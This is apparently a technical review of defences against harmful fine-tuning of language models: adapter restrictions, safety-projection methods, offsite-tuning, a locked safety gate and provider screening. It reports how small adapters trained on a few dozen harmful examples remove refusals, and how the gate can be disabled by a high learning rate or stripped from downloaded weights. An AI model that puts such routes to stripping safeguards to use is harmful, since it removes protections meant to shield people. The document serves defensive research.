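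Glarou and Jaggi count the extra tokens as protection, but a hospital would also fine-tune on PubMed to build a medical assistant. Two million tokens is a small dataset for a hospital, but fine-tuning on that much would only bring the model to where an unfiltered one starts. When they continued fine-tuning to about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone. Suppression would therefore limit a hospital's customization more than filtering would, while the insurer would probably not notice either.

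## Restricting customization to low-rank adapters

Besides limiting what a model knows through filtering, a provider can limit how customers change it by letting them train only low-rank adapters. An adapter of rank 8 has about 0.4% as many parameters as the weight matrix it modifies, so it might seem to leave little room for harm.

Low-rank adapters have enough capacity to remove a model's refusals. In the stress test by Hossain and colleagues, StrongREJECT scores after harmful training averaged 0.81 for adapters and 0.82 for full fine-tuning. The attack that succeeded on Llama-3-70B-Instruct used an adapter trained on 64 harmful examples, and the same attack raised Qwen3-32B's score to 0.86.

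### Why a small adapter is enough

A low-rank adapter has few trainable parameters, but together they can change every weight in the matrix. The rank limits the number of independent directions in which the adapter can shift a layer's output, so a rank-8 adapter can shift it in at most eight.

Refusals seem to need about that many directions, judging by the eight to ten that Guo and colleagues and Zhang, Ma and colleagues identified. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence of the same kind. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a model stops refusing when certain directions are removed from its activations, and Wei and colleagues (2024) showed that low-rank changes to the weights degrade safety.

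Wang and colleagues then used adapters to teach refusal. They picked the adapter's starting directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Gemma-2-9B reached a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 points higher than with full fine-tuning, although they trained only 0.19% of the parameters. If an adapter that small can teach refusal, its size probably wouldn't prevent it from removing refusal.

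A provider can't rely on a lower rank for safety either. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GuardSpace, trained rank-8 adapters on just two matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on 900 mathematics problems and 100 harmful examples raised the share of unsafe responses from 2.4% to 56.0%. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on harmless Alpaca data at ranks 16 and 32. Doubling the rank raised the unsafe share from 23.7% to 31.7% in Llama-2-7B-Chat but lowered it from 11.7% to 8.7% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

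Those runs also show that adapters don't reliably prevent accidents. Llama-2-7B-Chat had given no unsafe responses before the harmless training. Guo and colleagues' adapters preserved refusals much better after 100 harmless examples, so the benefit probably depends on the model and the training settings.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations to recognize harmful prompts answered with refusals. After ordinary adapter training, its accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer, so the adapter had moved the features that the refusals depend on. They also prove a lower bound on the interference:

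$$\lVert W_S\,G^\top\rVert_F > \gamma\,\sigma_{\min}$$

$W_S$ is the part of the weights that responds most to harmful prompts, $G$ is the gradient for the adapter's change, and the response of $W_S$ to the customer's harmless prompts is greater than $\gamma$. The bound implies that harmless training disturbs the safety weights if the training activates them. But $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest singular value of the error's gradient at the layer's output, can be close to zero, and then the bound guarantees almost nothing.

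Freezing the weights most involved in safety doesn't fully solve the problem, because a single direction can be spread across many weights. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with different shares of its weights frozen. Their harm measure, averaged over four kinds of attack prompt, was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10% frozen and 18.4 with half frozen. They then rewrote each matrix in coordinates taken from the model's activations on refused prompts. In those coordinates, freezing 10% lowered the measure to 14.7.

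### Four ways to constrain an adapter

Several methods accordingly restrict an adapter's directions. Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, edit the adapter after the customer has trained it. They subtract the weights of the base model from those of its safety-trained version, which gives a matrix $V$ for each layer. In selected layers they then project the adapter's change $\Delta W = BA$ onto the directions that $V$ contains:

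$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = P_V\,\Delta W$$

The projection $P_V$ discards whatever the adapter learned in other directions. Hsu and colleagues report that, with this projection, models fine-tuned on purely malicious data stayed about as safe as the original. Li and colleagues call the method unstable because its results depend on its settings, and they note that it requires the base model's weights.

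SaLoRA constrains the adapter during training instead. Li and colleagues run about 300 harmful prompts and their refusals through the model and record the 32 strongest directions, $U$, in each layer's output. A fixed matrix $C$ then removes those directions from whatever the adapter adds:

$$C = I - UU^\top, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W' + C\,B\,A$$

$W'$ is the original matrix minus the adapter's starting contribution, so the model behaves as before when training begins.

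In Llama-2-7B, the constraint removes only 32 of 4,096 directions, or 0.8%, but a SaLoRA adapter with ordinary starting values still learned commonsense reasoning less well than a plain adapter. Li and colleagues suspect that the constraint interferes with convergence. They compensate by starting the adapter from the parts of $W$ that the customer's data uses most. With that change, SaLoRA averaged 62.3% on eight reasoning tests at rank 32, compared with 60.5% for a plain adapter, and its unsafe share was 1.4% instead of 5.8%.

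The better starting point probably accounts for much of that lead. PiSSA, an adapter method that also starts from the model's own weights but has no safety constraint, scored 61.9% at rank 32 and beat SaLoRA by 0.2 points at rank 64. SaLoRA's other stated drawback is that its adapter file is twice the usual size, because the user also has to store the starting matrices.

GuardSpace applies its constraint to a layer's input. Zhang and colleagues collect the activations $X$ that harmful prompts send into a layer and find the directions $\hat Q$ in which $XX^\top$ has no strength at all. The adapter may respond only to those:

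$$P = \hat Q\hat Q^\top, \qquad (W' + BAP)\,X = W'X$$

The adapter therefore adds nothing on the reference prompts, whatever values $B$ and $A$ take. GuardSpace also gives the adapter a special starting point, but the projector provides most of the protection. Removing it raised the unsafe share after fine-tuning on mathematics from 3.6% to 52.0%.

The equation covers only the prompts used to build $P$. Zhang and colleagues expect the protection to extend to other harmful prompts if the reference set is varied enough. The unsafe share was 24.8% with 120 reference prompts and settled at 4–6% with more than 220. Each added prompt can also remove directions that a customer might have used, although task accuracy was stable across the reference set sizes they tried.

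CSULoRA, by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, edits finished adapters as Safe LoRA does, but it shrinks suspect directions instead of deleting them. It uses the same difference $V$ to estimate safety-related directions for both the input and the output of each layer. It then splits the adapter's change into the part that lies within both sets ($\Delta W_{LR}$), two parts that lie within only one, and a part that lies outside both. It keeps the first intact and scales down the others:

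$$\Delta W_\star = \Delta W_{LR} + \sum_{b}\frac{1}{1+\lambda_b}\,\Delta W_b, \qquad \lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{LR} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $E$ is the squared size of each part. Suppose $E$ is 10 for the part inside both, 20 for each of the two parts inside only one, and 50 for the part outside both. The denominator is 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15. The outside part has $\lambda = 50/15$ and keeps 23% of its strength, while the two mixed parts keep 43% each. Since $\lambda$ can't exceed 20, every part keeps at least about 5% of its strength.

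### Attack success and task scores

The table combines two sets of experiments. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Their task score is the average accuracy on film reviews, news sorting and school mathematics. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two newer models on 20,000 examples, 5% of them unsafe, to follow instructions with several constraints, and tested them on IFEval, a standard benchmark. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe response in the Llama-2 rows, and a response without a recognizable refusal in the other rows. Retained customization is the share of a plain adapter's gain that the constrained adapter kept.

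| Model | Adapter | Attack success | Task score | Retained customization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 2.4% | 35.8 | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Plain | 40.5% | 67.5 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safe LoRA | 17.6% | 64.7 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GuardSpace | 2.4% | 69.8 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 2.7% | 73.6 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Plain | 60.6% | 83.0 | 1.00 |
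| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | None | 2.5% | 76.5 | – |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | Plain | 48.9% | 84.4 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | Safe LoRA | 4.0% | 85.1 | 1.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | SaLoRA | 54.6% | 85.0 | 1.07 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | CSULoRA | 1.4% | 85.8 | 1.17 |

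In each set of experiments, the researchers' own method was the safest, which is a reason for caution, especially given how much SaLoRA's results varied. In tests by Li and colleagues, SaLoRA cut the share of unsafe responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 23.7% to 3.5%. In the table, it helps one model only partly and leaves the other less safe than a plain adapter does. Zhang and colleagues left SaLoRA out of their comparison because their reproduction did worse than every other method. However, the conditions differed, as Li and colleagues trained on harmless data and used about 300 safety examples, while Marchenko Breneur and colleagues added unsafe data and used 64.

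CSULoRA preserves most of the gains from fine-tuning, as Marchenko Breneur and colleagues write, but on Llama that means 60%. Their test may also overstate how well the method works. The difference $V$ covers everything the model learned between its base and instruction-tuned versions, including how to follow instructions, which is also the skill their fine-tuning taught. An adapter for tax law or pathology reports might learn mostly outside the directions in $V$, in which case CSULoRA would shrink more of it.

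The CSULoRA paper lists several limits. Its experiments covered few models, and its refusal detector looks for stock phrases without judging whether a response would help anyone do harm. The paper also cites Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety directions overlap with directions used for general learning, and notes that CSULoRA gives no formal guarantee.

GuardSpace has the best overall record, though only in its developers' tests. As they raised the harmful share of the mathematics data from zero to 20%, the share of unsafe responses stayed between 1.2% and 3.6%, while with a plain adapter it rose from 8.8% to 60.0%. On Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, GuardSpace kept 94% of the gain in mathematics. On Gemma-2-9B-IT there was no gain to keep, since the model solved 77.2% of the problems before training, 69.8% after plain adapter training and 70.2% after training with GuardSpace. All these tests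 measure refusals, and like gradient projection, these constraints probably wouldn't stop a model from learning hazardous facts.

### What customers lose without full fine-tuning

The comparisons so far have used a plain adapter as the baseline, but an adapter-only rule also prohibits full fine-tuning. For most small tasks, this reduces performance only slightly. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two methods in 72 pairs of runs matched for model, dataset and batch size. Full fine-tuning had equal or slightly lower error on unseen data in all 72 pairs. The adapters achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training between 3.1% and 12.6% of the parameters.

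The usual explanation for why low-rank adapters can suffice is that a fine-tuning dataset contains little information compared with the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, an influential 2025 comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning, calls it wasteful to use a terabit of weights to store what a model learns from a megabit or gigabit of data. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the results, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, says that a well-configured adapter can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation.

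An adapter runs out of capacity as the dataset grows. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, trained a model to write clinical notes from examples of about 6,000 tokens each. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning up to 30,000 examples, the largest size reported, but ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind at that size. This was a vendor's own test on one task, and an insurer sorting letters would probably have far less data.

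Customers lose more from this restriction when they need to teach a model a whole body of knowledge. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarizes work by Biderman and colleagues (2024), who trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning for both continued pretraining on raw text and instruction training. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction training but not for continued pretraining. A hospital that wants a model to learn its medical library would need continued pretraining, as would a publisher adapting a model to a language it handles poorly.

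*Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) compares adapters with full fine-tuning for speech recognition. The best adapter lowered the share of wrongly transcribed words by 2.28 percentage points, 77% of the 2.96-point reduction from full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning used twice as many hours of recordings, and the two methods performed almost equally on a second error measure.

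Rules about how customers train can reduce performance more than the low rank does. Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer* reports that adapters do worse when they cover only a model's attention layers, even with the same number of trainable weights, and that they typically need about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a median of about 33 times. A service that imposes a poorly chosen learning rate could therefore lose much of the benefit of customization. The plain adapters in the table covered only attention layers, so the retained-customization figures are relative to a weaker baseline than a well-designed adapter could provide.

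Besides costing less, adapters help customers keep the model's existing abilities. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that adapters stay closer to the original model's knowledge, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely. In Guo and colleagues' runs, adapters likewise preserved far more of Llama's general ability than full fine-tuning did. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods also leave very different structures in the weight matrices, so two models with the same score on one task may behave differently on other tasks.

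An adapter-only rule therefore hinders attackers who want to teach a model a large amount of hazardous material, for the same reason it hinders the hospital, but it barely hinders those who only want the model to stop refusing.

### Who can enforce the constraint

A fine-tuning service can impose any of these constraints. It can choose the rank and layers, build the projector from its own list of harmful prompts, and apply that projector to every customer's run. This adds little computation. In Li and colleagues' test, SaLoRA took 0.12 hours to prepare for a training run of about three hours.

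A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control how others fine-tune the model, as Hossain and colleagues note. Anyone who downloads the weights can use a plain adapter, fine-tune every weight, or remove a constraint that came with the model.

An honest downloader can still choose to use one of these methods. SaLoRA and GuardSpace need only the released model and a few hundred harmful prompts, so an insurer could add either to its own training. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA also need the base model from before safety training, which some developers don't release. If the insurer later publishes its model, that model is more likely to refuse harmful requests, so fewer accidentally weakened models circulate. A developer could encourage downloaders to use these methods by publishing a ready-made projector with the weights, though an attacker would leave it out.

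## Fine-tuning without receiving the full model

Customers of a fine-tuning service have to hand over their data, while people who download a model can ignore any rule that came with it. Some methods fall between these arrangements by letting customers train on their own machines with either a reduced copy of the model or the full model with one component locked.

### How offsite-tuning works

*Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) proposes a method for an owner who won't share a model and a customer who can't share data, such as a hospital with patient records.

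The owner first splits the model into a few bottom layers, a few top layers and the middle layers. In GPT2-XL, one of the test models, the customer trains the bottom two and top two of 48 layers. Xiao and colleagues call these four layers the adapter, although they are complete layers of the model, not low-rank additions.

The owner then shrinks the 44 middle layers into a smaller stand-in called the emulator. If the middle has $m$ layers and the emulator keeps $k$ of them, the kept layers are those at positions

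$$i_j = \Big\lfloor j\,\frac{m-1}{k-1}\Big\rfloor, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, k-1$$

For GPT2-XL, $m$ is 44 and $k$ is 16, so the emulator keeps layers 0, 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 43. Removing layers damages the output, so the owner repairs the emulator by distillation, which means training it to imitate the original middle section $E$:

$$L_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert E^*(x_i) - E(x_i)\rVert^2$$

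Here $E^*$ is the emulator and $x_i$ is the activation that the bottom layers produce for a piece of pre-training text.

The customer receives the four trainable layers and the emulator, freezes the emulator, trains the four layers on its private data, and sends only those layers back. The owner inserts them into the original model around the 44 unchanged middle layers.

The method depends on the emulator giving roughly the right gradient. Suppose the full model's gradient has length 10. A small step along the emulator's gradient still lowers the full model's error if the two gradients differ by a vector shorter than 10. Peng, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *FedPFT*, prove that training converges under a stricter condition,

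$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 < \tfrac12\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$$

where $\nabla f$ is the full model's gradient and $\delta$ is the difference. With a gradient of length 10, the difference has to stay below about 7.1. The theorem also limits the accumulated differences and assumes a convex error, which language models don't have.

### How much customization offsite-tuning keeps

Xiao and colleagues evaluated the method on eight question-answering tests. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The emulator column shows the reduced model alone after the customer fine-tunes it, and the plug-in column shows the full model with the customer's layers in place.

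| Model | Full model, untuned | Emulator, fine-tuned | Plug-in | Full fine-tuning | Retained customization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 | 0.80 |
| OPT-1.3B | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 0.88 |
| OPT-6.7B | 48.4 | 35.6 | 53.0 | Not run | – |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.0 | 42.0 | 52.1 | Not run | – |

Xiao and colleagues describe the plug-in results as comparable to full fine-tuning, which is fair for the final scores because they are only 1 to 2 points apart. But fine-tuning added only about 8 points, so customers using the plug-in lost an eighth to a fifth of the gain. On WebQuestions, where GPT2-XL gained most, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 1.5% to 26.4%. The plug-in raised it to 19.9%, achieving 74% of that gain.

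Distillation can greatly improve the plug-in's results. Xiao and colleagues also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. Full fine-tuning reduced GPT2-XL's perplexity from 20.44 to 13.58. The plug-in reduced it to 14.94 with a distilled emulator, which is 80% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, but only to 19.69 without distillation, which is 11%. The researchers lacked the computing power to distil emulators for the two larger models.

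In return, the customer's training takes much less time and memory. When Xiao and colleagues put low-rank adapters inside the four layers, GPT2-XL trained 6.5 times as fast on one GPU as with full fine-tuning and used 5.6 times less memory. The adapters didn't make the plug-in worse.

### Better emulators

Later researchers looked for emulators that give better gradients, are easier to make or are less useful on their own. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) chooses which layers to keep instead of dropping them at regular intervals. It repeatedly replaces half of the layers with small trainable networks, and when a combination has a lower error than the others, it raises the importance scores of the layers that stayed. The customer trains the most important layers, and the small networks replace the least important ones. The owner can then compress the attention matrices of the remaining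 layers, which weakens the emulator much more than the plug-in.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, build the emulator without any training. Compressing a weight matrix changes it by some amount $\delta$, and the software picks the compression with the lowest score

$$\Big\lVert \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w^2}\,\delta\Big\rVert_1 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\cdot\delta$$

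The first term uses the curvature to estimate how far the compression shifts the gradients, which should be as little as possible. The second estimates how much the compression raises the error, which should be large because the owner wants the emulator to perform badly. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The next table gives averages over the same eight tests.

| Model | Emulator | Emulator, fine-tuned | Plug-in | Retained customization |
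|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | ScaleOT, attention not compressed | 48.5 | 50.1 | 1.02 |
| GPT2-XL | ScaleOT | 45.0 | 49.3 | 0.93 |
| OPT-1.3B | ScaleOT, attention not compressed | 47.1 | 50.3 | 1.05 |
| OPT-1.3B | ScaleOT | 46.2 | 49.9 | 1.00 |
| OPT-1.3B | GradOT | 45.0 | 49.8 | 0.99 |

On these small models, the loss has almost disappeared. The ScaleOT paper attributes the ratios above 1 to better convergence when only important layers change, though a weak full fine-tuning baseline could also produce them. The GradOT experiments stop at 13 billion parameters and don't include full fine-tuning for models of 6.7 billion or more, so there is no ratio for models of that size. *FedProxy* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that offsite-tuning methods consistently fall short of fine-tuning the full model centrally.

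When an owner drops whole layers, the customer never trains the corresponding layers of the full model. In FedPFT, Peng and colleagues instead keep every layer but remove the least important neurons from its feed-forward part, so customers can train the attention part of each layer. They designed the method for federated learning, where many customers train on their own data and a server averages the results. Every few rounds, the server realigns the compressed model with the full one, because the differences between them build up.

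On QNLI, the question-and-passage test from GLUE, BERT reached 88.4% accuracy when customers had the full model, 87.5% with FedPFT and 83.9% with a federated version of offsite-tuning. If BERT started at the 50% expected from guessing, FedPFT kept about 98% of the full model's gain and federated offsite-tuning kept 88%. These models have only 12 layers. FedPFT also reveals more of the model than offsite-tuning does, because it gives every customer the original attention weights.

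### Offsite-tuning as a safeguard

Xiao and colleagues wanted to protect the customer's data and the owner's property, not to prevent misuse. Their method still prevents an attacker from fine-tuning the full model and keeping it, because the full model never leaves the owner, as with an ordinary fine-tuning service.

In this arrangement, the owner never sees the training data, so it can't use filters that read the examples or signatures based on their gradients or activations. It also can't enforce gradient projection, because the customer runs the training. A poison centre or crisis helpline would benefit, because the owner couldn't reject its files for resembling harmful ones, but an attacker would get the same privacy.

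The owner can still test the returned layers before serving them. It could also accept only low-rank changes and edit them as Safe LoRA does, without seeing any data. It is unclear how much harm these checks would have to catch. A method that transfers nearly all the benefit of legitimate training probably transfers much of the effect of harmful training too, but these experiments used models without refusal training, so they could not measure a loss of refusals.

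Apart from any contract the customer has signed, the only limit on misuse of the emulator itself is that it is a weak model. The customer holds its weights and can fine-tune it on anything. If the customer never returns any layers, the owner has none to test.

In several experiments, the emulator was fairly capable. After fine-tuning, the GPT2-XL emulator scored 45.4, better than the full model before fine-tuning. The GradOT emulators keep 60% to 70% of the original parameters, and the one made from LLaMA-7B scored 52.1 after fine-tuning, against 49.8 for the untuned full model. On image models, Xiao and colleagues found that the fine-tuned emulator came within one percentage point of the plug-in on all six tasks. They suggest that the tasks were too easy to need a large model, but an attacker's task might be easy as well.

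An owner who weakens the emulator also gives legitimate customers worse gradients, but the customized model can lose less performance than the emulator does. Compressing the attention matrices of the ScaleOT emulator for GPT2-XL lowered the emulator's score by 3.5 points and the plug-in's by only 0.8. However, these scores measure question answering, and a model that is poor at it can still comply with harmful requests. Even a much weaker emulator of a very capable model could be hazardous. Xiao and colleagues also leave open whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the emulator and the adapter.

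### Releasing the model with one part locked

A developer could let people run and fine-tune the full model while protecting only a small part of it. Huang and colleagues call this a partially protected open-weight release, and in August 2026 they proposed the Unidirectional Safety Gate as the protected part. The gate uses the signature described earlier, the ratio $r(h)$, which is low when an example's activation $h$ resembles those of known harmful examples. When the ratio is at or below a threshold, the gate blocks the gradient, so the earlier layers learn nothing from that example.

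The gate sits after the model's last layer and consists of two calculations that cancel out. With $W$ built from the directions that harmful examples barely use, the first multiplies each token's activation by a number:

$$y = s\,h, \qquad s = h W h^\top$$

The second recovers the original activation:

$$h = y\,\big(y W y^\top\big)^{-1/3}$$

Suppose activations have two coordinates and harmful examples use only the first. For $h = (3, 4)$, $s$ is 4² = 16, so $y$ is (48, 64). The second calculation takes the cube root of 64² = 4,096, which is 16, and divides $y$ by it to recover (3, 4). For a harmful example such as (3, 0), $s$ is zero and no gradient flows back, but $y$ is also zero, so the second calculation can't recover the activation.

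Huang and colleagues avoid exact zeros by choosing directions that harmful examples use very little instead of not at all. The model's output then stays the same, and they block the gradient with an explicit rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{if } r(h) \le \tau$$

This rule provides nearly all the protection. Whenever $s$ is above zero, the two calculations together leave the activation unchanged, so by the chain rule they leave the gradient unchanged too. The protection therefore depends on the customer's training software applying the rule.

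### What the gate blocks

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the last five layers of two models on harmful examples from three collections. The table shows attack success in percent and, in the last column, the share of safe examples whose gradients passed the gate. Booster and Antibody are defences that make a model learn less from harmful data.

| Model | Harmful data | Before | After, no defence | After, Booster | After, Antibody | After, gate | Safe examples passed |
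|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | JailbreakBench | 4 | 55 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | HarmBench | 5 | 29 | 9 | 19 | 5 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | BeaverTails | 7 | 21.5 | 30 | 13.5 | 7 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 1 | 74 | 62 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 4 | 37 | 10 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 3.5 | 78 | 43.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 69 |

Attack success with the gate is identical before and after training in all six rows. The set-up nearly guarantees this, because the threshold was high enough to block all the attack data, leaving the five layers nothing to learn from. The result is much less informative about an attacker who tries something new.

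Covering more kinds of harm also blocks more of honest customers' safe data. The activations of a varied harmful collection soon fill every direction, and the exact version of the method ran out of unused directions after 13 to 91 examples. The approximate version can handle more. For Qwen on BeaverTails, with the threshold set to block 95% of harmful examples, all safe examples passed with about 200 harmful examples in the reference set, but only a little over 60% passed with 500.

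These pass rates apply to the model at release, and ordinary customization can change them. Huang and colleagues fixed the threshold for Qwen on BeaverTails and continued training on data unlike the reference set, which their appendix describes as benign.

| Learning rate | Safe examples passed at the end | Harmful examples blocked at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 79% | 100% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 78% | 100% |
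| $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 59% | 100% |
| $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 100% | 0% |

In the third row, the customer's own training makes the gate block more of the customer's data, and in the last row it disables the gate. Xiao and colleagues included the highest rate in their search for good settings, so an honest customer could choose it and disable the protection without knowing it was there.

Huang and colleagues don't report how well a gated model learns a new task, so we don't know how much customization survives the gate. The released model answered Alpaca questions as accurately as the original, at 66% for Qwen and 60% for Llama, but that measures whether existing performance held up. When they kept adjusting the threshold during training on Alpaca, at least 95% of the examples passed the gate in five of the six settings. An insurer's letters would probably pass too, and the model could learn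 from nearly all of them. But Qi and colleagues also used Alpaca to show that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so a gate that lets this data through may do little to prevent such accidents.

### Keeping the locked part in place

The results assume that nobody deletes, bypasses, replaces or separately retrains the gate. Huang and colleagues exclude such attacks because they expect them to take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, and they consider attackers with one GPU and about 100 harmful examples. This assumption is hard to accept when the model is simply released for download. The two calculations cancel each other out, so the model works normally without them, and whoever has the files controls the training software.

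They list freezing, encryption and structural entanglement as ways for the provider to harden the gate. They also tried fusion, in which a single trained block replaces the second calculation and the model layer after it. Removing the gate would then damage the model, because the fused block is trained to take the gate's distorted activations as input. They call this a preliminary feasibility check and say they trained the block with limited data and effort. They don't test whether an attacker could remove the fused gate.

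Hardware attestation could enforce the lock more directly. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner can't read or change, and can sign a statement of which program is running. A developer could encrypt the gate, or a whole section of the model, and release the key only to a machine whose signed statement shows the approved training software. This could also fix the main weakness of offsite-tuning as a safeguard, because the approved software could screen the customer's data inside the sealed area and tell the model's owner only whether it passed, keeping the hospital's records private.

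Nvidia has offered a sealed mode with attestation on its data-centre GPUs since the H100, and Intel and AMD sell server processors with similar features, but consumer graphics cards lack them. Researchers with physical access to the machine have extracted secrets from several sealed systems, and an attacker who owns the machine would have the same access. Attestation is still more of a proposal than a tested safeguard for fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues mention encryption but don't build it, and none of the offsite-tuning experiments above used sealed hardware. Customers would also lose some freedom, since an insurer could fine-tune such a model on a suitable rented server but not on an ordinary office workstation.

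## Fine-tuning services that screen data and audit results

A provider that trains customers' models on its own machines can inspect each job and refuse to deploy the result, instead of relying on a locked component. These checks don't change the training itself, so a customer whose job passes can keep the full benefit of fine-tuning. Customers lose that benefit when a provider rejects a legitimate job or stops offering fine-tuning, and both have happened.

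### One job, from sign-up to use

Suppose an insurer wants to fine-tune a hosted model on 1,000 letters. The provider can check the job at five points, starting with the customer's identity. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) for its fine-tuning service, Tinker, require accurate account details. Microsoft requires a subscription to Azure, its cloud platform. Knowing who the customer is doesn't show the provider what a dataset will do, but it makes a ban harder to evade. If a later check caught an attacker's job 56% of the time and the attacker could keep opening new accounts, at least one of three independent attempts would get through about 82% of the time (1 − 0.56³).

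The provider then screens the data. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an automatic check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before training starts. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers' own content filter settings don't change them. OpenAI also screens files, and the title of a thread on its forum, *Fine-tuning blocked: "Unsafe training file"*, quotes the error customers see when a file fails.

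During training, the provider could mix example refusals in with the insurer's letters. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 to 50 refusals to repair accidental damage after training, so the extra computation should be small. Neither the Microsoft guide nor OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* mentions this step. OpenAI leaves the repair to customers, who can consult its published rules for model behaviour to decide what training data to add after a failed test.

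OpenAI then tests the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and if the model misses any of them, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the finished model and scores the responses for the same four kinds of content as in its data check. In Microsoft's general tool for safety evaluations, one GPT-4o model attacks the system under test and another labels the responses by risk.

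Microsoft's four categories don't include weapons or hazardous science, so a model that learned virology from a customer's files could pass both checks. OpenAI's category for illegal acts comes closer, but it covers advice and instructions, not knowledge.

Once the insurer starts using the model, the provider can keep checking prompts and responses because the model runs on the provider's machines. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to monitor customers by automated or manual review, though it accepts no duty to do so, and can suspend their access. It also lets customers download some of the open models they have fine-tuned, and it can't monitor the downloaded copies.

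### What customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it shut out organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027. Eight days later, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every model fine-tuned from them. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 on the last day would therefore last about a week, although OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

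OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the closure in its timeline. It recommends that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 customers move to GPT-6 Luna, which they would have to steer by prompting. The newer model may well sort letters better from a prompt than GPT-4.1 did after fine-tuning. But OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists advantages of fine-tuning over prompting, such as training on more examples than fit in a prompt or making a small, cheap model excel at one task. The closure takes more customization away from honest customers than any safety check at OpenAI did, because it applies to all of them.

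Other providers still offer fine-tuning. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) was still extending reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's own responses and training favours the high-scoring ones. In May, Microsoft (2026) opened it for GPT-5, but only to approved customers. Google Cloud offers fine-tuning of Gemini models for tasks such as classification and summarization. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova models, two Llama 3.1 models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) announced support for Nova 2 Lite, and the 66% is Amazon's own figure.

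The models that customers can fine-tune are mostly older or smaller than the ones they can prompt, and customers increasingly need approval to fine-tune the stronger ones.

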